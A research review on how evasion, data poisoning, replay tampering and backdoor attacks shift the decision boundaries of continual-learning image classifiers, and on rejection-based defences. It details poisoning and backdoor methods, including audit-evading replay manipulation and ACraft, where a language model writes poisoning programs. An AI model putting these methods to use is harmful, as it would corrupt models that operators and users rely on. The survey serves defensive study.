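# Defences that keep a continual learner's decision boundaries stable under attack: adaptive rejection, consistency constraints and contrastive losses

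## Continual learning, decision boundaries and attacks: the basics

In continual learning, a model trains in stages on data that arrive over time, usually without full access to the earlier data. *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) gives the example of a cancer detector that must learn new types of cancer as researchers describe them. Retraining such a model from scratch is expensive, so its operators update the existing one. Unlike an ordinary classifier, a continual learner therefore has decision boundaries (the lines between its classes) that keep moving after release. An attacker can look for inputs that the current boundaries misclassify, or tamper with the data used in later updates. Both can be called "boundary-destabilising attacks", though this is not an established term.

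The defences come from separate lines of research. Some reject suspicious inputs or training examples, some keep a model's outputs steady from one update to the next, and some pull the examples of each class closer together. They are alternatives to older methods that train on attacked inputs or prove limits on what an attack can do.

### From input to class

A neural-network classifier has two parts, a feature extractor and a head. The feature extractor turns an input, such as an image, into a list of numbers called features, which are ideally close together for similar inputs. The head turns the features into one score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. Some continual learners classify inputs without using logits. For example, iCaRL, a widely used method, stores a few examples of each class, averages their features into a prototype, and assigns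 a new input to the class whose prototype is nearest to the input's features.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier's top choice changes from one class to another. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) defines the boundary using the logit margin, which is the score of one class minus the highest score among the others. The classifier picks the class when this difference is positive, and the input is on the boundary when it is zero. The margin, as distinct from the logit margin, is the distance from an input to the boundary.

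Researchers use "margin" for several different quantities. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) separates the gap between output scores from two distances to the boundary, one measured in input space and one in feature space. The difference matters because an input can have a wide score gap and still lie close to the boundary if the scores change steeply nearby. The Lipschitz constant, L, limits that steepness: the gap can change by at most L for each unit the input moves. If the gap at an input is q, then no move shorter than q/L can change the class. With a gap of 2 and a constant of 4, the input is safe within half a unit. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) builds on this older result to detect attacks. It argues that an attacker limited to small changes can push an input only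 slightly past the boundary, so successful attacks should cluster near it.

### Learning in stages

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) illustrates the three settings of continual learning with musical instruments. Suppose a network is trained first on images of pianos and guitars, then on images of saxophones and violins. In task-incremental learning, the network is told at test time which pair an image comes from and only has to choose within it. In class-incremental learning, it isn't told the pair and must choose among all four instruments. In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same while the inputs change, as when a model learns to recognise the same objects indoors and then outdoors. The class-incremental setting is the hardest, and boundaries matter most there, because the network has to separate guitars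 from violins without ever training on both at once.

Continual learning is difficult because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on later tasks reduces accuracy on earlier ones. Each update shifts the network's parameters towards values that suit the new data and away from those that suited the old. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small shifts would mostly cancel out, but experiments in 1989 and 1990 found drastic losses in accuracy after even a little new training. The same network can learn both old and new tasks when their examples are mixed together, so the cause is not a lack of capacity.

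Making a model resist change helps prevent forgetting (stability) but makes it harder for the model to learn anything new (plasticity). Average accuracy may not show which of the two has failed. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a model scoring 0% on its first task and 100% on its second has the same average as one with the scores reversed.

There are three standard remedies. Replay mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into the training data for the new one. Weight penalties add a term to the loss (the quantity that training minimises) that grows as important parameters move away from their old values. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), estimates each parameter's importance from how strongly a small change in it would affect the loss on earlier tasks. "Elastic" here refers to the network's weights, not to rejection thresholds. Distillation trains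 the updated model to reproduce its earlier version's outputs on a chosen set of inputs, without constraining the parameters directly. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) uses the new task's own inputs, so it needs no stored data.

How well each remedy works depends heavily on the setting. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) split the ten handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset into five pairs, trained networks on one pair after another, and then measured accuracy over all pairs.

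| Final accuracy on Split MNIST (%) | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| Weight penalty (EWC) | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Distillation (LwF) | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 |
| Replay, 100 stored examples per class | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| All data at once | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

The 20% in the last column is roughly what a network would score if it recognised only the two most recent digits. Weight penalties and distillation barely improve on that. The authors suspect that these methods preserve what the network knew about telling 0 from 1, and then 2 from 3, but give it no way to compare a 1 with a 2. On Split CIFAR-100, a harder set of images, EWC scored 8.2%, distillation 25.6% and replay 37.6%.

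Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, tested a related idea more directly by saving a copy of the feature extractor after every stage and combining all the copies, so that nothing the model had learned could disappear. The combination still did worse than a model trained on all the accumulated data together. They conclude that distillation can only retain knowledge, while replay also restores some of the benefit of training on old and new data together. This complicates defence, because replay depends on a store of old examples, which an attacker can corrupt.

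### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the stage at which the attacker acts. In an evasion attack, the attacker makes a small change to an input after training, so that the input crosses the model's unchanged decision boundary and the model misclassifies it. In data poisoning, the attacker moves the boundary itself by inserting or altering training examples to damage or steer the model. The simplest form is label flipping, which changes only the examples' labels.

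In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that the model learns a hidden response to a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and later adds the trigger to an input to produce that response. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The model can behave normally on inputs without the trigger, which makes a backdoor hard to notice in routine testing.

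*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces adversarial machine learning to 2004, before deep learning became widespread, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a linear filter. The paper describes attackers by their goal, knowledge of the system and capability, and later work largely keeps that scheme. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker can do little more than send queries and read the outputs, and many cases fall in between. The hardest test for a defence is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of both the model and the defence.

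Continual learning affects poisoning more than other attacks, because an attacker can corrupt the training data at every update instead of in a single training run. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes the attacker by how many tasks they can poison, how large a change they can make each time and what pattern the changes follow. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) observes that a single mislabelled example in the replay memory does harm repeatedly, because the learner reuses this memory as trusted data at every future update.

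Poisoning one task can also harm another. Most earlier work looked at poison that brings back forgetting of past tasks, while Kluss and Bunzel study poison that stops the model from learning future ones. In their simplest attack, images of a handwritten 2 are labelled 9 in an early update, so the model already associates that label with 2s when the genuine 9s arrive. The attacker needs only one batch of training data and knowledge of a future label, with no access to the model.

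Evasion attacks work on continual learners much as they do on other networks. In *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2023) attacked several continual learners in all three settings and could make them misclassify inputs from both old and new tasks as a class the attacker chose.

### Perturbation limits and gradient attacks

An evasion attack with no limits would be trivial, since the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Researchers therefore decide in advance which changes are allowed. The most common limit, L∞, lets the attacker change each pixel by at most a small amount ε. Another, L2, caps the straight-line distance between the original and the altered input. Limits differ in other fields; someone who disguises malware, for example, has to keep the program working. A robustness figure means little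 unless it is reported with the limit and the attack used to measure it.

Within the limit, the attacker wants the change that raises the model's loss the most. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of size ε in the harmful direction on every pixel at once. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

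$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here x is the original input, xᵗ its altered version after t steps, y the correct label, θ the model's parameters, L the loss and α the step size. S is the set of allowed changes, and Π moves any result outside the limit back to the nearest allowed point. FGSM is the special case of a single step with α equal to ε.

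Goodfellow and colleagues argue that invisible changes to an input can have large effects because they add up across its many dimensions. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting each input by ε in the worst direction changes the output by ε × m × n. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so if the weights average 0.1 in size, shifting each pixel by 0.1 changes the output by 7.84. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. With ε at 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) raised the error rate of a simple MNIST classifier to 99.9%.

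A single-step attack can miss the worst case, and even PGD is not guaranteed to find it. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were nearly the same, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence concerns the model's loss, however. If a defence also rejects suspicious inputs, an attacker has to avoid rejection too, which plain PGD is not designed to do.

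### A worked example

If a nearest-mean classifier like the one in iCaRL uses a single feature, every input is a point on a line. With the mean of class A at 0 and the mean of class B at 4, the boundary is at 2. If the points of A follow a normal distribution with variance 1, about 2.3% of them lie beyond 2, and the classifier labels them B. An evasion attacker with an A point at 1.2 has to move it by 0.8 to reach the boundary.

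Suppose a poisoner adds 25 points at −1, all labelled B, to the 100 genuine B points. The mean of B falls to (100 × 4 − 25 × 1) / 125 = 3.0 and the boundary moves to 1.5. The error on A rises from 2.3% to 6.7%. If B has the same spread as A, its own error drops to 0.6%, so the average error over both classes rises only to about 3.7%, and overall accuracy understates the harm to A. Evasion is also easier, because the point at 1.2 now has to move only 0.3 to reach the boundary. If the 25 points enter the replay memory, the boundary stays wrong for as long as they remain there.

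A backdoor needs a second feature, one that is 0 for every genuine input and 10 when the trigger is present. If the attacker places the 25 points at 0 on the first axis and 10 on the second, again labelled B, B's mean moves to 3.2 on the first axis and 2 on the second. For clean inputs, the boundary shifts only from 2 to about 2.2, and average error rises from 2.3% to about 2.5%. But a typical A input with the trigger is now closer to B's mean (8.6 units) than to A's (10 units), so the classifier labels it B.

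Real networks are more complicated because an update also changes the feature extractor and can move every class at once. The line example still shows where a defence can act.

Rejection can act on inputs at prediction time or on single training examples. If the poisoned classifier refuses every input within 0.5 of its boundary, the share of A that it wrongly accepts as B returns to 2.3%, but it also turns away 13.6% of legitimate A inputs. A filter on training examples would easily catch poison points at −1, which lie five standard deviations from the genuine mean of B. An attacker who knows about the filter might place the points at 2 instead, but would then need 100 of them rather than 25 to do the same damage.

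A defender can also judge an update as a whole. If B is an old class with trusted past data, the mean of 100 genuine B points should be within about 0.2 of 4, so a drop to 3.0 stands out. If B is new, the defender has no earlier data to compare it with, and even a genuine class centred at 4 reduces accuracy on A to some extent. The defender can also add a penalty to the loss when stored A examples between 1.5 and 2 switch to B after the update.

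The last place is the feature space. If training halved A's standard deviation without moving the means, the poisoned boundary at 1.5 would lie three standard deviations from the centre of A, and the error on A would be about 0.1% even with all 25 poisoned points still in the data.

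## What attacks do to the boundaries of a continual learner

Most attacks designed for continual learners are poisoning attacks, although an attacker can also prepare an evasion attack on one version of a model and use it on the next. The damage from poisoning depends partly on what the attacker can reach, which may be the data for one or several tasks, a copy of the model, or the system that runs the training. Data is usually the easiest to reach, and *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison a web-scale dataset for less than $60.

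### One corrupted task

*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who supplies the data for a single task, as one of several data providers might, and has no access to the model or to any other task. The attacker applies an ordinary image corruption, such as Gaussian blur, to some of the images and leaves every label correct.

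The main experiments use learners that store no old examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained with LwF learned five tasks of two classes each, and the attacker controlled the third task. Pawlak and colleagues blurred the training images of one or both classes in that task. For comparison, they trained a network on all ten classes at once (joint training) with the same images blurred. The test images were always clean.

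| Final accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF, no attack | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 | 60.5 |
| LwF, both classes blurred | 59.1 | 39.9 | 65.4 | 57.8 |
| LwF, one class blurred | 43.8 | 41.9 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
| Joint training, no attack | 93.4 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Joint training, both classes blurred | 94.1 | 0.1 | 93.1 | 74.9 |
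| Joint training, one class blurred | 93.8 | 46.2 | 92.7 | 83.8 |

Blurring one class harmed the continual learner much more than blurring both, although it corrupted half as many images. Earlier tasks lost 18.5 points and later ones 13.7. In joint training, the same blur hurt only the poisoned task.

The difference comes from the other images the network trains on alongside the poisoned ones. During the third task, a continual learner trains on only two classes. If one is blurred and the other sharp, the network can separate them by sharpness alone, without learning much about the objects themselves. Sharpness then counts as evidence for the unblurred class. Every test image is sharp, including those from the other four tasks, so many of them fall on that class's side of the boundary. Joint training removes this shortcut because the network also trains on sharp images of eight other classes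 in the same run, and its loss would rise if it assigned them all to one class.

Pawlak and colleagues likewise suspect that the corruption leads the classifier to rely on a false cue. The learner's mistakes fit this account. By the end of training, it almost never predicted the blurred class on clean images, and it predicted the unblurred class far too often, mistaking images of other classes for it.

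The same reasoning explains the other rows of the table. When both classes are blurred, sharpness does not separate them, so the continual learner still has to tell them apart by shape, though it learns the shapes from poor images. In joint training, the blur sets both poisoned classes apart from the other eight, so the network comes to rely on the blur and recognises almost no clean images of the poisoned classes.

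Making the learner more resistant to change doesn't solve the problem. When Pawlak and colleagues made the LwF penalty ten times stronger, the attack did about 40% less harm to later tasks but more than twice as much to earlier ones. One possible reason is that LwF preserves the model's old outputs on the new task's inputs. If those inputs are blurred, the penalty keeps the outputs stable on blurred images but does little to stabilise them on sharp ones.

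Corrupting every class in a task can reduce overall accuracy more than corrupting half of them. On CIFAR-100, with ten classes in the poisoned task, accuracy fell from 48.8% to 39.1% when the attacker corrupted all ten and to 39.9% when they corrupted five. The gap was clearly larger on Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images and had twenty classes in the poisoned task. Accuracy there fell from 41.3% to 29.7% with all the classes corrupted and to 35.1% with half. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, corrupting half the classes did more harm to later tasks, while corrupting all of them mainly hurt earlier ones.

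To do serious harm, the attacker has to heavily corrupt nearly every image of a class. Changing 80% of the images in half the classes did much less harm than changing all of them, and the mildest corruptions had almost no effect on other tasks. An attacker would rarely control that much of an ordinary training set, but a single supplier might well provide all the data for one small update.

Second, replay largely removes the harm to other tasks. With 2,000 stored examples and one class of the third CIFAR-10 task blurred, a learner scored 73.8% on earlier tasks, compared with 73.9% without the attack, and its accuracy on later tasks didn't fall. The stored images let the learner compare tasks, which it can't do when it trains on each in isolation. Pawlak and colleagues warn that this result is too favourable to replay, because a real attacker might poison several tasks, while theirs poisons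 only one and so everything already in the memory is clean.

A learner's operator may not notice an attack by checking accuracy on the new task. Operators normally set aside part of the new data for validation. If an attacker has blurred the data, the validation images are blurred too, so accuracy on them looks reasonable. Pawlak and colleagues therefore look for poisoning by examining how the update changes the network's features.

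### Blocking classes that have not arrived yet

An attacker who also knows a label that the learner will meet later can interfere with that class in advance. In one attack, Kluss and Bunzel try to do this by labelling images of a 2 as 9 before any genuine 9s arrive. They tested it and five other attacks on learners that met ten classes, one at a time. About half of their 4,480 simulations were unattacked runs for comparison.

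On MNIST, mislabelling an earlier digit reduced iCaRL's accuracy on the later digit for every pair tested, by as much as 62 points. On CIFAR-10, mislabelling reduced accuracy by up to 40 points with DER, which adds a new feature extractor at each stage and freezes the old ones. Freezing protects the old features, including their false association with the new class's label.

A second attack keeps the labels but swaps the images, so the first 9s in training are labelled 2. On MNIST, the drop in accuracy on the later class reached 60 points when the first class in the sequence contained images of the last, and it shrank as the two classes came closer together in the sequence. On CIFAR-10, the swap mostly caused forgetting, of up to about 25 points, and DER learned the later class about as well as it did without the attack.

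Both attacks replace all the data for a class, which a person looking through the images would probably notice. The other four make small changes that are hard to see, but the attacker needs a copy of the model and must know how it learns. Two of these four alter the target class's own training images. They reduced accuracy on that class's clean test images to nearly zero in almost every case, while changing fewer than half of its 5,000 training images on average.

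The remaining two alter the class just before the target and had mixed results. Accuracy on the target often barely changed, and in some runs it rose, once by more than 20 points. The simulations show that an attacker can block a future class with crude mislabelling, or spoil a class by subtly altering its own data. They give much weaker evidence that subtle changes to one class can reliably block the next.

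### Forcing a model to forget

Other attackers wait until the model has learned a task, then poison later data to make it forget that task. Liu and Ditzler compare two ways to do this. In label flipping, the attacker adds mislabelled images from the old task to the data for a new one. Liu and Ditzler's own method, PACOL, leaves the labels unchanged and makes small changes to the new task's images, chosen to push the model's parameters in roughly the direction that flipped labels would.

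Researchers poisoned between 1% and 5% of the data in the last two of five tasks and measured accuracy on the first task. One of their learners used generative replay, in which a second network produces imitations of old examples. Without an attack, this learner scored 87.1% on the first task of Split MNIST.

| Accuracy on the first task of Split MNIST (%) | 1% poison | 5% poison |
|---|---|---|
| PACOL, attacker has the model | 71.9 | 65.7 |
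| PACOL, attacker does not know the model's design | 72.5 | 63.7 |
| Label flipping | 22.9 | 4.3 |

An attacker without access to the model could do about as much damage by building a substitute from a sample of the old task's data. The damage depended more on the images. On Split CIFAR-10, 1% of PACOL poison lowered accuracy on the first task only from 78.3% to 76.9%, and 3% lowered it to about 75% or 76%. Label flipping usually did more damage than PACOL, but mislabelled images are easier to filter out.

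These results complicate the case for replay. On a version of MNIST in which each task rotates the digits by a different angle, flipping 1% of the labels cut the generative-replay learner's accuracy on the first task from 93.3% to 49.6%. A learner using the weight penalty EWC had less accuracy to lose and fell from 63.2% to 60.8%. In the blurring experiments, stored images corrected a false cue by showing the network sharp examples of other classes. Flipped labels, however, contradict the replayed examples, so the network has to fit similar images under two labels.

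An attacker who has the model does not need the old data. In *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023), the attacker has the current model and the next task's data, but has no earlier data and does not know which continual-learning method the victim uses. The attacker first uses the model to reconstruct rough substitutes for the old examples, which worked about as well as the real ones. The attacker then adds noise to the new task's data so that training on it increases the model's errors on the substitutes.

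Abbasi and colleagues measure forgetting by backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on each earlier task between the moment the model learned it and the end of training:

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(A_{T,i}-A_{i,i}\right)$$

T is the number of tasks, and A_{t,i} is the accuracy on task i after the model has learned task t. A value of −10 means accuracy on earlier tasks has fallen by ten points on average.

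Without an attack, EWC had a backward transfer of −5.2 on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. This fell to −29.1 when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of the same maximum size lowered it to −12.2, so part of the damage came from degrading the images. With a limit of 0.1, random noise had no measurable effect (−5.1), but the attack still lowered backward transfer to −12.6. These results are from the task-incremental setting, where forgetting is usually mild.

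The stronger attack is also fairly easy to notice. A change of 0.3 per pixel is large for a photograph, and accuracy on the new task dropped from 68.3% to 25.5%. Abbasi and colleagues also tested a more cautious version that tries to preserve accuracy on the new task. Under that version, new-task accuracy was 42.2% and backward transfer was −24.7. An operator with clean validation data would still see a problem. Strengthening the EWC penalty weakened the attack slightly but considerably reduced the learner's overall accuracy.

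Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, assume the attacker has the model and the training data of every task. This access allows a far more selective attack, which tries to make the model forget one chosen task while keeping its outputs on the others steady. To keep those outputs steady, the attacker uses distillation, which continual learners also use to reduce forgetting.

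They tested the attack on permuted MNIST, where each task rearranges the pixels of the digits in a different fixed order. With EWC, poisoning the fifth task lowered final accuracy on the first from 90.3% to 60.1%. Accuracy on each of the other four stayed within about two points of its unattacked value. Random noise lowered accuracy on the first task only to 86.6%. With Synaptic Intelligence, another weight penalty, the attack lowered first-task accuracy from 91.0% to 51.9%.

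The attack was less precise on Split MNIST. When it targeted the first task of a learner trained with EWC, accuracy fell by about five points on that task and almost 16 on the second. Han and colleagues attribute this to the shapes that digits share, such as 1 and 7 or 3 and 8. The tasks in permuted MNIST share fewer pixel patterns, which probably makes it easier to damage one without harming the others. When the attack damages only an older task, an operator who keeps no old data and checks only the newest task would see no sign of it.

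### Letting a language model design the attack

*Automatic Attack Discovery for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning via Large Language Models* (Kang, Wu and Wang, 2025) describes ACraft, a system that uses a language model to design poisoning attacks on few-shot learners. These learners start with base classes that have plenty of training examples, then add new classes from a handful of examples each. ACraft prompts the language model to write attack programs and measures how much each one lowers the learner's accuracy. It then uses reinforcement learning to decide whether to refine a program, combine several or start over. An attacker using this method needs to poison each new task and also to train and test the target, or something close to it, many times.

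The main target was CLOSER, a few-shot learner, on the miniImageNet dataset. After eight updates, it scored 53.3% without an attack and 8.0% with ACraft's poison. Poison made with FGSM and PGD, two standard evasion methods, left it at about 46%. Four other learners scored between 53% and 60% after eight updates without an attack, and between 9% and 11% with ACraft's poison. The search took 47 minutes with GPT-4o mini, a small language model.

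The paper contains errors, so its results need some caution. Its table gives CLOSER's average accuracy under attack as 17.13%, but the text gives 23.10%, so the figures for the last update are safer to use. Two of the four hand-designed attacks also have identical results at every stage, which suggests a mistake. Still, small errors can't explain a gap as wide as the one between 8% and 46%.

Few-shot learners are easy to disrupt because each class mean is computed from so few images. Moving one image in a class of five shifts the mean by a fifth of that distance, compared with a five-hundredth in a class of 500. Kang and colleagues suggest that standard perturbations fail because their effects on the few training images cancel out during the update, leaving the poisoned prototype almost where the clean one would have been. ACraft's attacks also damaged the base classes. On CUB-200, a set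 of bird photographs, accuracy fell by about 70% on the base classes and 45% on the new ones.

### Tampering with replay

An attacker inside the training system may not need to change any data. Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026), in *Amnesia*, consider an insider who controls only which stored examples the learner replays. The insider can't alter the images, labels or model, but can read logs of the model's recent loss on each stored example. Sharshar and colleagues also assume that the operator audits the replay, so the insider has to keep the number of replayed examples fixed and the mix of classes close to that of the memory.

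They tested four replay methods on four image datasets, with a memory of 500 examples. One of them, ER-ACE, limits how much learning a new class disturbs the features of old classes. It was generally among the hardest to damage, but it still lost almost half its accuracy on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 34.2%, and the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks rose from 15.2 to 56.9 points. This version of the attack usually passed the audits. Another version, which used a different measure of the class mix, often did more damage but was easier to detect.

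Sharshar and colleagues attribute the harm to imbalanced rehearsal. The learner replays a fixed number of examples, so replaying more from some classes leaves fewer from others, and it gets worse at recognising the classes it replays less.

Their own audit figures make this hard to accept as the full explanation. In the CIFAR-10 test with ER-ACE, 95% of replay batches used no more than 1% of the permitted change in class mix. Each batch contained 50 images, and if these were spread evenly over ten classes, swapping one image for one from another class would use about 4%. So once the learner had trained on all ten classes, the mix can hardly have changed in most batches.

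The insider also favoured high-loss examples within each class. This may have caused much of the damage, although accuracy rose to 68.6% when Sharshar and colleagues prioritised examples in this way without controlling the class mix. The experiments show that whoever selects the replayed examples can do great harm, but the mechanism remains unclear.

### Backdoors that outlast updates

A backdoor in a continual learner has to persist through later training, because the forgetting that erases old tasks could also erase the model's response to the trigger.

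Backdoors can affect even tasks that the model learned from clean data. Liu and Ditzler describe earlier work on these "false memories" by Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020). After the model has learned a task correctly, the attacker adds images with a faint trigger and a wrong label to the data for later tasks. At test time, the model misclassifies images from the original task when they carry the trigger. Abbasi and colleagues note that this kind of backdoor keeps working as the model learns further tasks.

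Sharshar and colleagues summarise two longer-lasting versions that Guo, Kumar and Tourani presented at USENIX Security in 2025. The Blind Task Backdoor requires the attacker to intervene during every task, while the Latent Task Backdoor requires access to only one task and stays inactive until the class it targets appears in a later update. Poisoning about 4% of the data was enough for a high success rate, with very little loss of accuracy on clean inputs. A test soon after the poisoned update could miss the latent version, because the class it targets may not have been added yet.

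This makes backdoors different from the other attacks. When poisoned data moves the boundary between ordinary inputs, the model makes more mistakes on clean images, and an operator can find them with clean test data from the right task. This can be difficult in practice, because Han and colleagues' attack shows up only in the task it targets, and an attack on a future class shows up only after that class arrives.

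A backdoor changes the model's answers mainly in a part of the input space that contains no clean images. In the worked example, it left the error on clean inputs almost unchanged. The model's outputs on stored examples of old tasks would barely change, so a penalty that keeps those outputs steady could leave the backdoor in place.

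## Refusing suspicious inputs with an adaptive threshold

A classifier with a reject option can decline to answer. It gives each input a suspicion score and refuses inputs that score above a threshold. Some methods score confidence instead and refuse inputs that score too low. A fallback, such as a human reviewer, then has to handle the refused inputs.

Refusing suspicious inputs also blocks some legitimate ones. If one input in 1,000 is an attack and the false rejection rate is 5%, the classifier refuses 4,995 legitimate inputs out of every 100,000. Even if it also catches all 100 attacks, 98% of its refusals are mistakes. Raising the cut-off reduces these mistakes but lets more attacks through.

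Researchers usually count a refusal as an error if the input is unaltered and as a success if an attacker has altered it. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that this does not penalise a model for refusing altered inputs that it could easily have classified. One earlier defence, CCAT, refused only 1.8% of unaltered MNIST digits. But an attacker could make it refuse 99.3% of the digits tested by changing each pixel by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is nearly invisible.

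### Unusual features at several layers

*Deep neural rejection against adversarial examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2020) introduced deep neural rejection, which refuses inputs whose features differ from those of the training data. Some earlier detectors of this kind checked only the network's last layer, where a small change to an input can make it look just like a member of the wrong class. Others checked several layers, but most had to be trained on attacked inputs, which take a lot of computing to generate.

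The method takes features from three layers of a trained network. For each layer, it trains a support vector machine, a type of classifier, to predict the class from those features. Another support vector machine then combines their outputs into one score per class. The score for a class falls as an input moves away from that class's training examples, so an input far from all the training data scores low for every class. The system refuses an input if its highest score does not exceed a threshold, which Sotgiu and colleagues set so that the system would refuse 10% of unaltered inputs.

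The tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with an attack designed to get past the defence. The attack lowers the score of the correct class and raises the score of the strongest wrong one, which also steers the input away from the region the system refuses. Small changes to the inputs raised the refusal rate, because they left the inputs far from all the training examples. Larger changes moved the inputs among the examples of a wrong class, and the system accepted them. Using three layers worked slightly better than using only the last one, and both versions were more robust than the undefended network.

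### Disagreement near the input

Consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), the method Chen and colleagues propose, refuses inputs that lie close to the decision boundary. It first predicts the input's class. It then runs a small PGD attack on the input, looking within a fixed radius for a nearby point that the network classifies differently:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}\hat{y}(x) & \text{if } \hat{y}(T(x))=\hat{y}(x)\\ \text{reject} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

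Here ŷ(x) is the predicted class and T(x) is the point that the small attack reaches. The radius acts as the cut-off, since a larger radius leads to more refusals.

For example, suppose an attacker can move an input by up to 8 units, every unaltered input is at least 6 units from the boundary, and the system refuses any input within 2 units of it. An input moved by less than 4 units stays more than 2 units from the boundary, so the system classifies it correctly. Moving an input by the full 8 units can take it at most 2 units past the boundary, where the system refuses it. Without the reject option, the system would misclassify that input.

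Real images are often closer to the boundary than this. Chen and colleagues therefore start from a network that has already had adversarial training, meaning training on inputs altered to raise its loss. They chose the radius so that CPR would refuse about 5% of correctly classified, unaltered images on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and about 1% on MNIST. For comparison, they used the same networks but refused the inputs with the lowest confidence, at the same false rejection rates.

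The table gives results for networks trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. The system fails if it accepts and misclassifies an image altered by an attack, or if it refuses or misclassifies an unaltered image. Refusing an altered image does not count as a failure.

| Images on which the defence failed (%) | Confidence cut-off | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 | 50.0 | 42.9 |
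| CIFAR-10, changes up to 16/255 | 84.9 | 78.1 |
| SVHN, changes up to 8/255 | 47.1 | 38.0 |
| SVHN, changes up to 16/255 | 87.4 | 81.3 |
| MNIST, changes up to 0.3 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| MNIST, changes up to 0.4 | 100.0 | 13.3 |

Training used the smaller limit for each dataset. CPR helped in every case, but it still failed on over 40% of CIFAR-10 images at the smaller limit and over 75% at the larger one.

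These figures come from attacks designed to defeat CPR. The strongest attack looks for an input that the network confidently misclassifies both before and after CPR's own search. The attack therefore pushes the input well past the boundary instead of just over it. On SVHN, the TRADES version of CPR was robust on 71.1% of images against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, but on only 62.9% against the strongest tailored attack.

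An attacker who only wants to disrupt the service has an easier task. If any refusal counts as a failure, robustness on CIFAR-10 falls from about 57% to 46% or less. On MNIST it falls from 95.8% to 0.4%, so the attacker can force a refusal for nearly every digit. CPR is also slow. With ten search steps, each prediction needs twelve forward passes and ten backward passes, while an ordinary classifier needs one forward pass.

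### Why a fixed cut-off goes stale

Deep neural rejection and CPR both set the cut-off once, for a network that does not change afterwards. In a continual learner, an update can change both the scores of old inputs and what counts as a legitimate input.

The earlier example of classes on a line, with means at 0 for A and 4 for B and a standard deviation of 1, shows both problems. If the system refuses any input more than 2 units from the nearest mean, it refuses about 2.3% of legitimate A inputs. If an update stretches A's standard deviation to 1.5, the same cut-off refuses 9.1%. If an update shrinks it to 0.5, the system refuses almost no legitimate A inputs, but it now accepts an attacker's inputs up to four standard deviations from A's mean.

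Suppose the learner then adds class C, with its mean at 8. Before the update, the system accepted inputs between −2 and 6 and refused genuine members of C above 6. Afterwards, it accepts everything up to 10, including attack inputs it would previously have refused.

A strange input is also more likely to resemble at least one class when there are more classes. If it has a 5% chance of passing each class's cut-off, and these chances are independent, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one cut-off with five classes and a 40% chance with ten.

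### Resetting the cut-off as classes arrive

Most work on adaptive thresholds comes from novelty detection, which *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) defines as detecting objects that the learner has not learned. A good novelty detector is not necessarily a good defence, because it may reject harmless new objects and accept an attacker's slightly altered picture of a familiar one.

Because a learner can't tune its cut-off on classes it has never seen, Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez (2023), in *Continual Improvement of Threshold-Based Novelty Detection*, treat each known class as new in turn. They train on the other classes and find the cut-off that best separates the left-out class from them, then average these cut-offs to get the initial one. Whenever the learner later detects a new class and receives labelled examples of it, they work out which cut-off would have been best and average that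 with the current one.

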